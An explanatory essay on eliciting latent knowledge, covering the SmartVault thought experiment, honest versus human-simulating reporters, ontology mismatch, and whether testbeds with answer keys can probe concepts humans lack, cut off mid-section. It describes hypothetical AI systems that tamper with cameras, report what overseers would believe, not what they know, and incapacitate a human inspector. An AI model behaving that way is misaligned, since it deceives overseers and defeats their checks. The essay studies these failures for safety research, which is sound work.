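# Whether any testbed can contain knowledge in concepts humans lack

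## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including things people can't check. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not state in its output. For example, a model that predicts video may need to represent that someone has covered the camera to predict the next frames correctly. But it outputs only frames, and the frames from a covered camera can look ordinary.

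The problem took its present form in December 2021, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend, published a long technical report called *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report introduced a thought experiment and a few terms, and researchers still use both. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under better and worse oversight, explains the problem with two terms the report coined, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

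### The SmartVault

In the thought experiment, the owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even a very sophisticated robbery when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The core of that system is the predictor, a model trained to predict observations. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it outputs what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure checks a great many action sequences for one whose predicted video would rate well. The appeal is that the owner can use plans nobody understands, since judging how they turn out seems to be enough.

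But people rate each plan by watching a predicted video of its outcome. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for lay readers, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If the deception is good enough, the predicted video looks the same in all these cases and earns the same rating, so the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond.

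Christiano and colleagues think the predictor knows, in the sense that matters here, that the diamond is gone. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after a long and complicated series of events, and it could hardly have done so if nothing inside it reflected the tampering. They also point out that the missing fact is mundane, since anyone can understand what it means for a camera not to show what is really in the room.

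The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. The 2021 report accepts this as a precaution but argues against relying on it. A sufficiently clever plan might defeat any number of sensors, and the report describes needing more and more equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI as dangerous in itself.

They would rather ask the predictor, so they add a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. The reporter is a second "head", an extra output on the same network, and it shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is going on. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", the owner could reject the plan without learning how the theft worked.

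### Two reporters with the same score

Training a reporter takes labelled examples, each with a video, a question and the right answer. People can supply reliable labels only where they can tell what happened. The natural scheme is therefore to collect labels while a weak AI runs the vault, using plans people can follow from start to finish, and hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer honestly in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and putting that understanding into words may well be the most natural way to get the labels right.

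Unfortunately, a reporter can get the answers right in more than one way. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a human would believe after seeing the same observations, so it needs only the video and the actions from the predictor.

In an easy case, a thief lifts the diamond off the pedestal in full view of the camera and leaves. The predictor's internal state places the diamond outside the building, so the direct translator answers that the diamond is no longer on the pedestal. The human simulator gives the same answer because any viewer would conclude this from the predicted video, which shows an empty pedestal. The person who labels the example agrees with both.

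In a hard case, a much stronger AI runs the vault. A thief puts a screen showing the undisturbed room in front of the camera, then takes the diamond. The predictor represents the screen and the theft because it needs both to predict the video. The direct translator therefore answers "no". The human simulator answers "yes", because a person who saw the video of a diamond on a pedestal would be satisfied.

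The training set does not distinguish the two reporters because it does not contain the hard case. Including that case would not help, since the person labelling it would have written "yes" and the label would have counted against the honest answer. On the cases where people do know what happened, both reporters have exactly the same loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, might therefore arrive at either reporter.

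Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a person mislabels even one training example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues spend little time on this because they see several ways to cope with it. A developer could, for instance, penalise only answers that a human is confident are wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the outcome. They worry more that the two still tie when every label is correct.

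Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalized that tie as a theorem. Their running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but nobody has measured the sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend on whether an answer about it is true. The theorem states that in this setting, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on how the model behaves is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

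The theorem does not rule out a strategy that produces honest models nearly every time, or one that looks inside the network and prefers some internal structures to others. ARC had made a similar guess early in 2022 in its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, advising entrants that better data alone would probably not solve the problem and that a solution would have to penalise something about a model's structure.

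### Ontology

In the formal setting that Friedl and colleagues use, every variable in the environment has a unique name, and a question refers to one of these variables. The person asking and the model answering therefore share a vocabulary from the start. In the SmartVault they might not, so the direct translator may have to translate between the model's concepts and the person's.

A person's or model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by picturing both the human and the predictor as reasoning with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable, but instead have one for each position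 (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position.

Here the two ontologies differ, but anyone who knew how the predictor stored its information could write a short loop to translate between them. The reporter goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and sets the human's variable to that option. If the diamond is very far away, the reporter answers "out of the country".

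An ontology mismatch is a difference between the model's concepts and the human's that makes translation between them non-obvious. The mismatch in the coordinate example is about as mild as possible. The 2021 report also considers much stranger ones, up to models whose internal workings a human might not recognise as concepts at all. For those cases, it acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot specify what the translating functions should do, or say why one should expect such functions to exist. The human simulator has no comparable difficulty, because it works from the video, and what a person would conclude from a video does not depend on how the predictor represents the room.

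Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. They do not require the reporter to teach anyone a new concept. If the thief used physics that no human has discovered, the reporter may leave the physics out, so long as it does not report that the diamond is still there. So in the case they fear most, a human could easily understand the answer but would lack the concepts to follow how the predictor reached it.

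### One counterexample is enough

The 2021 report tests methods on paper, through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the world could be, including how the predictor works inside, and then a bad reporter that the strategy might produce in that world. The builder may reply that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible once someone fills in the details. If that reply fails, the strategy counts as a failure, and the builder has to propose another.

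The breaker does not have to show that the scenario is likely. Real networks are messy and surely do not consist of one tidy Bayes net, as the paper acknowledges. But a predictor could work at least partly that way, and the breaker can reject any strategy that would fail if it did.

The breaker may only use cases in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. A case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake is allowed, but one in which someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because it is unclear whether it is still the same diamond.

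ARC sets such a strict standard mainly because a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. ARC also thinks theory is faster, since researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The report considers a series of strategies and gives a counterexample to each. When ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals, it described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

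The rule is a good way to screen methods for anyone who wants a guarantee. It is much less useful for estimating how often a method would fail in practice, and ARC conceded in its contest post that the situations it describes may or may not come up. A developer with an actual model and a promising way to train reporters would want to try the method and count the errors.

### Keeping score

Suppose the developer does try the new reporter on a plan that nobody can follow, and it answers that the diamond is safe. A direct translator would give this answer if it were true, but a human simulator would give it either way. The developer has nothing to compare the answer with, because no one can label the hard case for either the training set or the test set.

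Researchers get around this problem with a testbed, an experimental setting in which they can score a method for extracting knowledge against an answer key. The answer key is a set of correct answers that they keep out of the method's training signal. In one common arrangement, they train the knowledge into the model themselves. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of the internals of a video model, mentions two examples from earlier work: language models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears, and models that use a secret word while denying that they know it. In both cases the experimenters know the right answer, so they can check whether a method recovers it.

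Christiano and colleagues preferred theory but wanted experiments too. In a footnote on what they would do if handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they say they would like to train reporters on weaker data and evaluate them against held-out overseers. An overseer is the person or model that supplies the labels from which a reporter learns. In the same footnote, they say they are uncertain how to extrapolate from such experiments.

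That uncertainty is largely about concepts. Experimenters can easily stage a theft behind a covered camera, record that the diamond is gone, and check which reporter gives that answer. It would be much harder to stage a case where the predictor understands the theft in concepts humans lack, because the people who build a testbed must also write its answer key, which can contain only what they can find out and state. This raises the question of whether a model's knowledge can ever lie outside human concepts if experimenters must know the answer.

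## What it means for humans to lack a concept

A model can go beyond human concepts in two ways. People may be unable to state the fact they would want to know, or they may be able to state it easily while the model represents it in concepts they lack. In the second case, people can still ask an ordinary question such as "Is the diamond in the room?", however strangely the predictor represents the room.

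The difference matters for testbeds because an answer key limits what experimenters can ask, but not how the model arrives at the answer.

### The question and the representation

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. An overseer asks whether this is the same chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may not think of the chair as a single lasting object, but it ought to say yes, because in the overseer's picture "it's the same chair" explains why the chair looks the way it did then. If someone has swapped in a lookalike, that explanation is false, and the AI shouldn't give it even if the swap relied on principles the overseer doesn't understand.

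This assumes a correct way to get from fields to chairs exists. A reader of the 2021 report asked ARC whether its hard cases were ones where the AI has no concept of the diamond being in the room. ARC replied that it always assumes a true translation exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily. Its example was an AI that discovers new physics and thinks in terms of strings in a four-dimensional manifold. The strings still make up a universe with tables and apples in it, and an AI able to work out the physics could also work out where the apples are. ARC worries that training may not reward the AI for doing so.

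The 2021 report bases this assumption on the intuition that the predictor's model and the person's model must both correspond to reality somehow, since both predict the world well. A translator could in effect go from the predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the person's model. The authors go ahead without a proof because they can construct plenty of cases where the right answer is obvious anyway. They would solve those cases before turning to ones where it isn't obvious.

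Sometimes the problem is the human concept. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way the overseers can explain such a cluster, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present. They would want it to say no if someone had poisoned the guests. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle the right answer.

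Other facts don't answer any question humans have. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since Alice had no better account of why people pick the numbers they do. If she asks for the capital of France, she does have an account of his answer, which is that he knows it. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and makes him say "Paris", "he learned it in school" is plainly false, and a reporter that gives this explanation has failed.

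One forum reply to the report illustrates what this standard leaves out. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If an owner at that time had a vault that turned his jadeite into nephrite and he asked whether the jade was still there, the correct answer would be yes. But he would have lost something he might have cared about a great deal if he had known the difference, and he would have had no way to ask about it.

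ARC accepts this kind of loss. It thinks there is a good chance that answers to ordinary questions are enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people alive and well, those people can learn the missing concepts later.

### Four grades of lack

A model's representation can be more unfamiliar to some people than to others. "Humans lack this concept" can mean at least four things, and we may learn little about the others from an experiment that reproduces one of them.

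A lack is *local* when the overseer doesn't have the concept but other people do. For example, someone who believes in miasma today could ask a doctor.

An *undiscovered* concept is one that nobody has but that people could learn, such as the concept of a virus in 1763. Some of the chess concepts that researchers have extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, may have been undiscovered.

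An *unaffordable* concept is one that people could learn, but only with an impractical amount of time or effort. For example, learning it might take a large team fifty years when a decision that depends on it is due next week.

An *unreachable* concept is one that no human could learn, with any amount of time and help.

These grades describe people's relation to a concept, so a concept can change grade without any change to the model. For example, an undiscovered concept becomes a local lack once a few people learn it.

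Whether a concept is merely undiscovered or would take more time and resources to learn than people have also depends on what help they get. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens handing humanity the code for the simulation it lives in, along with enough computing power to run it. Working out the simulation's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the running code, people might match its parts to familiar objects in "a mere few years". A trained predictor is a bit like that code, because people can study it without first discovering what it has learned. Even so, Christiano and colleagues don't expect anyone to have time to carry out the full procedure.

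It is hard to distinguish concepts that humans could learn only with impractical effort from concepts they could never learn. With enough paper, a person could compute a network's output by hand, and no single step would be too hard. But they wouldn't come away with the network's concepts, just as someone can copy out a proof in a language they can't read without understanding it. Having a concept presumably requires being able to use it, by recognising new cases and seeing what follows from them. By that standard, nobody knows whether today's networks contain concepts that humans could never learn.

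### Three kinds of mismatch

The 2021 report describes three ways in which an AI's ontology might differ from a human's, and they fall into different grades.

In one scenario, the AI uses lower-level physics than humans do. Humans might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or humans might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. The authors find this picture useful but don't think it is very likely. If it did happen, they expect ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up, and a translation between the AI's concepts and ours would be relatively easy to find.

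At worst, then, this is an undiscovered concept, and the examples are milder. The concept of atoms is at most a local lack today. Physicists already have the concept of strings and have written a great deal of mathematics about it, but they lack the knowledge of whether string theory is true.

In another kind of mismatch, the AI uses higher-level abstractions that humans lack. The report describes a hypothetical AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without considering what any individual person believes or wants. The AI's reasoning therefore also leaves out something that humans care about. A question about one person's beliefs would still have an answer, and the AI should be able to predict what that person will say. But a reporter might need a long calculation to derive the person's beliefs from the AI's principles, and simulating a human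 observer might be easier.

If someone could write such principles down in a few pages, humans would lack them only because no one had discovered them yet. Principles that only worked as a set of a hundred thousand interlocking regularities would take too much effort to learn, even if each regularity was easy to understand.

The authors worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the AI's way of thinking isn't cleanly higher-level or lower-level than the human one. They suggest that rules about how to think might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or that the model might reason directly over a mass of correlations that capture real patterns but have no hierarchy. They point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but also found quite a lot they couldn't.

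Bridging these mismatches could take too many resources or be impossible, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell which from the outside. Some mismatches might present neither problem. Christiano and colleagues say it is also plausible that models mostly think in human concepts that researchers haven't yet found. Researchers' failure to read a network so far is weak evidence that it is unreadable.

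### A patient's sex in the retina

A neural network has answered an ordinary question using cues that no doctor could name. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and found that it could tell men's eyes from women's. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that if you picked one man's photograph and one woman's at random, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

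Eye doctors had not thought that a person's sex could be predicted from a photograph of the retina. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result showing that it could. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 with a model that clinicians built without writing any code.

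The ability is real but weaker outside the original data. In Korot and colleagues' study, accuracy fell from 86.5% on their own validation set to 78.6% on photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 on photographs from a mixed population of clinic patients.

The researchers could score all of these networks without knowing how to see sex in a retina, because each patient's sex was on record. In one of Korot and colleagues' validation images, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the model's answer, which was marked wrong, matched the genetics. The model could have got a single image right by luck, but the case shows that an answer key can contain mistakes even when the question is simple.

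Finding out which features the networks use has been much harder. The usual tool, a heat map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, report that Poplin's maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Korot and colleagues found that their model was correct for 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and 85.4% of the rest, so the fovea probably matters too. But a heat map shows only where the useful information is, not whether the network is responding to the width of a vessel, its colour or its angle.

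Another approach starts from things doctors already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same team, which combined vessel angles, optic disc shape and colour intensities to predict sex with an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

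Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, studied visualisations of what it responded to, and used them to guess 14 specific ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine of these showed a significant difference in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine did so again in another 400. Men's retinal vessels were longer in total, with more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

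They then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. After a short training session on the new features, the ophthalmologists improved by about 2.6 standard deviations, a very large effect.

So at least some of the differences between the two groups of photographs were undiscovered, and doctors could learn them quickly. But it would be an exaggeration to say that doctors lacked the concepts. They already had the ideas of vessel length, branching and darkness, but didn't know that these differ by sex. The experiment also showed only that the five features differ between men and women, so the network could be relying on something else.

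The remaining cues could belong to any grade. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis. The cues may also differ between patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* raises the possibility that diabetic eye disease adds sex differences that healthy eyes don't have. Korot and colleagues suspect that doctors may never be able to explain the prediction fully, because the network combines tiny variations across enormous numbers of pixels in a way no human can. If they're right, part of the cue is at best too laborious for humans to use, even though the network only has to answer "male" or "female".

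### Could a concept be out of reach for good?

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of an unreachable concept makes sense. The best-known argument is in Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), which rejects the view that different people or cultures might organise the world in ways that others could not understand at all.

Davidson ties having a conceptual scheme to having a language, so that two schemes differ only if people can't translate between the languages. He asks what would make something a language if nobody could translate any of it. Defenders of untranslatable schemes tend to say that such a scheme still organises the world or fits the evidence. Davidson replies that organising the world, like organising a closet, means organising the separate things in it, and that anyone who can pick out the things an alien scheme organises already shares a good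 deal with the aliens. He also thinks that a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply a set of true sentences.

The alien scheme is then a body of sentences that are mostly true but that no one can translate. Davidson rejects this idea using the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. A theory of truth for German has to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson argues that we don't understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true apart from such translations, so "true but untranslatable" doesn't describe anything we can understand.

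Davidson treats partial failures of translation separately. To interpret a stranger, you have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, because otherwise you could never work out what their words mean. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Once you assume this much agreement, you can find particular differences, but Davidson thinks there is no clear way to decide whether a given difference is in concepts or in opinions.

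In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson by imagining a world whose only inhabitants have the permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, yet a philosopher among them might use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that they can express every truth. Nagel sees no reason why we couldn't be to some other beings what the nine-year-olds are to us. We can't say what we would be missing, but we can form the general idea that reality includes things we can't conceive of.

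I find it hard to see the two as flatly opposed.

Adults can translate nearly everything a nine-year-old says, so Nagel's example shows that someone can share most of our concepts and still be unable to grasp a particular one. Davidson's main argument is against conceptual schemes that have nothing in common with ours.

The SmartVault example requires only the weaker kind of gap, because Christiano and colleagues consider cases where the AI can already predict how humans use the relevant words, including in hypothetical situations.

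So the main argument applies only to the most extreme version of unreachable concepts. Davidson's point about partial failure applies to all four grades. The retinal cues and the vibrating strings both looked at first like cases of missing concepts, but on inspection were at least partly cases of missing knowledge.

A predictor also differs from Davidson's stranger because it outputs video instead of speaking. The 2021 report's informal test for knowledge doesn't require translating the whole system. Roughly, some feature of the model's computation must reliably track a fact, and the model must predict better because of it. But someone has to be able to state the fact to apply the test. The test can support the claim that a model knows about a theft in an unfamiliar way, but not that it knows something no human could express.

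### Cheap interpretations

The forum reply with the jade example also makes an argument that doesn't depend on strange concepts. Even if training could guarantee a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state, the reporter would still need a dictionary linking words such as "diamond" to parts of that state. The only evidence about the dictionary would be the teacher's answers, and many dictionaries could make those answers true. One might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if diamonds and eggs played similar roles in the training examples.

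Simple arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a network has a million internal features, each either on or off, and each has an even chance of matching the teacher's yes or no on any question by accident. After 10 answers, about 977 features would match every one. After 30 answers, probably none would. But a dictionary can also combine features, for instance by taking "yes" to mean that two particular features agree. There are about 500 billion pairs, and about 466 of them would still match all 30 answers.

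Each new answer halves the number of accidents like these, but more data doesn't remove a dictionary that a person or training process builds to fit the teacher. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could do something similar by predicting the teacher's answer and then finding a reading of the predictor's state that makes it true.

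In the covered-camera case, the predictor represents both the theft and the fact that the screen will show a diamond on a pedestal. A reporter could link "the diamond is on the pedestal" to what the screen will show. Its "yes" would then be a faithful translation by its own dictionary, but the owner would still lose the diamond. The owner wants a translation under the dictionary that people intend, and the labels don't fully specify that dictionary.

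The principle of charity helps an interpreter because people mostly agree about the world. It goes wrong when a reporter learns from human labels, because training then favors interpreting the predictor as agreeing with the human every time, even when the predictor is more accurate.

The problem can arise even if the human and the model share every concept, but the four grades affect how well people can check the dictionary. If the lack is local, the overseer can bring in someone who has the concept. If the concept is undiscovered, people have to learn it first, as the ophthalmologists did. If it is unaffordable or unreachable, they can't inspect the translation directly and can only compare the reporter's answers with facts they have established another way.

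## The argument that planted knowledge is always human knowledge

An experimenter who plants a fact in a model has to know the fact first. It is easy to move from there to the view that no testbed can tell us about a model with concepts people lack. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. To score a method for extracting knowledge, experimenters need an answer key.
2. People can state everything in an answer key in human concepts.
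3. A model that learns such knowledge represents it in human concepts, or in something simply related to them.
4. Whether the method works depends on that relation.

The conclusion is that success in a testbed shows nothing about a model with alien concepts.

Researchers have published parts of this argument, though apparently not all of it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) state the first premise in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They consider experiments impractical in areas where human experts struggle, because there would be "no source of ground truth".

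Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) come close to the third premise in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tests whether strong models trained on labels from weaker models can outperform those weaker models. They warn that GPT-4's pretraining text very probably included simple science questions like the ones in their tests. A future model might instead learn abilities that nobody has written down, for example through reinforcement learning. They use the term "pretraining leakage" for cases where a model's pretraining text contains human statements of the knowledge that a test treats as unknown to humans. They think this leakage could make their results too optimistic.

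According to the forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally unlike ours, at least where it matters.

The conclusion is too strong even if all four premises are true. A method that fails when the model's concepts are human is unlikely to work when they aren't, so a testbed can at least eliminate methods. The premises support the weaker claim that success in a testbed is not enough reason to trust a method on a model with alien concepts.

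### Scoring without a human answer key

People can often check an answer they could not have supplied. If a model outputs factors of a 300-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the result. Software can check formal proofs, and the owner of a vault can open it to check what is inside.

Researchers have also looked for knowledge that no person could have put in an answer key beforehand. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers searched AlphaZero for chess concepts outside human knowledge. They tested the concepts they found by trying to teach them to four grandmasters, and report that they succeeded.

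Another proposal takes the correct answers from the model itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input, is given by some function of the machine. The property can be familiar, such as whether the model refuses to answer, or foreign, such as whether neuron 1383 fires. To test whether a person has learned the concept, researchers show them new inputs, ask them to predict its value for each, and compare their predictions with what the machine computes.

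All these cases still have an answer key, but no person wrote it. A defender of the argument can therefore amend the first premise to say that experimenters need some reliable source of answers, human or not. The amended premise is hard to deny, but it makes the second premise less certain, because a source that need not be human is not obviously limited to human concepts.

Sources like these have limits. The value of neuron 1383 is a fact about the network, and the owner can't tell from it whether the diamond is there. Looking at the outcome can also fail in the cases people fear. Christiano and colleagues consider sending a person into the SmartVault to write a report, but in their worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

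Burns and colleagues suggest doing without an answer key and looking instead for properties that honest answers should have, such as consistency across many prompts. In the comments on his 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Paul Christiano hoped that enough checks would rule out most dishonest ways of answering, and that honesty might be the easiest remaining way to pass. Another commenter disagreed, replying that a model could also be coherent but often inaccurate, or fall anywhere between that and full accuracy.

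Mallen and colleagues have some evidence on this from testing Contrast Consistent Search, which trains a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) mostly without labels. The method searches for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one, and that doesn't assign 50% to everything. They measured how well the probe did on hard questions in contexts where they had trained the model to answer falsely.

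When fitted to easy questions in truthful contexts, the probe recovered 54% of the gap between a probe trained on false labels and one trained on true labels. It recovered only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including the kind used in the test, so consistency was evidently not enough to identify the truth.

Mallen and colleagues could see this only because they had an answer key. The best defence of the first premise is probably that even if researchers find a way to score methods without a key, they will want to test it first on a case where they have one.

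### Stating an answer and understanding it

A person can write down the right words or symbols for an answer without having the concepts needed to understand it.

People can receive and repeat information without being able to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser readings to a human operator. The operator receives every laser measurement and could read the numbers aloud, but can't interpret them. The drone's AI may be much better at judging an object's distance and shape.

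The same goes for what the agentic interpretability paper calls "superhuman chess concept 37". Anyone can write "this position is an example of concept 37", and a grader who knows only the concept's number can mark the sentence right or wrong.

The second premise therefore has two readings. If "state" means writing an answer in symbols people can read, the premise is true of any key experimenters can use. But it then doesn't support the third premise, because writing the labels as "yes" and "no" doesn't affect how a model works out which label to give. If "state" means that people understand what the answer is about, the premise does support the third, but it is false of a key that a machine has filled with examples of concept 37.

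A defender could reply that concept 37 is irrelevant, because the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is in the room, and anyone who can state that answer also understands it.

This is a good reply, but it helps the people who build testbeds, because experimenters can put "the diamond is gone" in an answer key even if the model reaches that answer through concepts the experimenters lack.

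The model may also lack a concept that humans have. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, which assumes the model has a variable for the thing in question. They ask, but do not answer, what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the model's representation of the world. Experimenters could have a correct key for such a variable, but a reporter that matched the key would not be reporting the model's belief, because the model would not have one.

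### A random table and a random program

The following example is the author's own. Nobody has run it as an experiment here, and its figures are arithmetic.

A question with 20 yes/no inputs has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible input combinations. Suppose the experimenters flip a coin for each combination and record the results in a table. The table fits in 131,072 bytes, much less than an ordinary photograph, so a large enough network could memorise it.

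No human knows this table of coin flips by heart, but it would be odd to say the model has a concept humans lack, because it has learned a list of facts and nothing it can apply to a new case. If the experimenters leave 10,000 entries out of training, the model will get about 5,000 of them right, because the other flips carry no information about them.

Suppose the experimenters instead fill in the table with a randomly generated program of 200 steps. Each step picks two values at random from the inputs and the results of earlier steps, and combines them with one of the 16 logical operations on two values. The result of the last step is the label. The experimenters throw away any program whose label is nearly always the same or depends on only a few inputs.

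Such a program takes about 3,470 bits to write down, roughly a three-hundredth of what the random table takes, so there is something shorter than the table for a model to learn. If a model trains on 100,000 entries and then gets 990 out of 1,000 unseen entries right, when guessing would get about 500, it must have learned something general. Training might well fail to get this far, since some short programs are very hard to learn from examples.

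It's unclear whether this is a concept humans lack. The experimenters can compute every label, but they can't look at 20 inputs and see the answer, and reading the program probably won't help them much. The model can give the answer at once. It can't have learned the rule from human writing, because the program didn't exist until the experimenters generated it.

On the other hand, people can state the random program's rule completely. Each of its 200 steps is simple logic, and a patient person could work through them all by hand. Mastering the rule would also only let someone produce more labels, whereas the concept of a virus helps people explain an outbreak, predict the next one and think of ways to prevent it.

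It seems best to call this a rule that humans don't grasp, and to keep the word "concept" for something that has broader use. But even a rule like this shows that the two readings of the second premise are different, because the experimenters can state every answer while a model may reach those answers in a way that nobody understands.

As it stands, the example would still be a poor test of honesty. A human who looks at 20 arbitrary inputs has no particular belief about the label, so a human simulator would have no belief to imitate. The experimenters would need to give their overseer a cruder rule that matches the program on some easy inputs and gives wrong answers on others. Mallen and colleagues built their false answers similarly. In their addition questions, for example, the false rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

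### Different ways to represent the same answer

Contrary to the third premise, a model that learns something people can state need not represent it even roughly as people do. A model that learns to say which dates fall on a Monday, for example, could memorise a calendar, count forward from a known Monday, or turn the date into a number and take the remainder after dividing by seven. The answers would be identical, but a probe that worked on a model using one method might find nothing useful in a model using another.

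The premise is more plausible if it is limited to the testbeds researchers usually build. Researchers tend to start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, then train it a little more. Mallen and colleagues used questions such as whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. Their models had presumably already been trained on text about cities and hemispheres, written by people who had both concepts.

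Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with images. They took a vision model trained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without category labels, and fine-tuned it on labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. The fine-tuned model was much more accurate than AlexNet. Researchers can therefore draw out an ability even when the model never saw the answers in its original training. But the categories were still human ones, and accuracy alone doesn't show how closely the model's own way of sorting pictures resembled ours.

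This premise is also in some tension with the fear behind the argument. Some researchers accept the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says roughly that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world is easiest to describe that way. If the hypothesis is true, a model will represent planted facts much as we do, but a powerful AI will probably think in familiar concepts too. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* suggests that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. If it is false, it is less clear why a model that learns our facts should also adopt our concepts.

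Someone could consistently hold both views by pointing to how models learn. A model that learned from human text might use human concepts, while one that learned mostly by trial and error might not. This is close to what Burns and colleagues say about pretraining leakage, and it seems reasonable. But it makes the third premise a claim about the models researchers currently use, and they could also build a testbed around a model that was never trained on text.

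### Methods that might work anyway

The fourth premise is that a method's success depends on how the model's concepts relate to ours. Christiano and one of his readers disagreed about a version of this.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asks whether a model trained to be honest where people can check will stay honest where they can't. His example is a language model that has learned English and French, whose overseers know only English. The overseers could train it on correct answers about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, then test it on questions about tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad.

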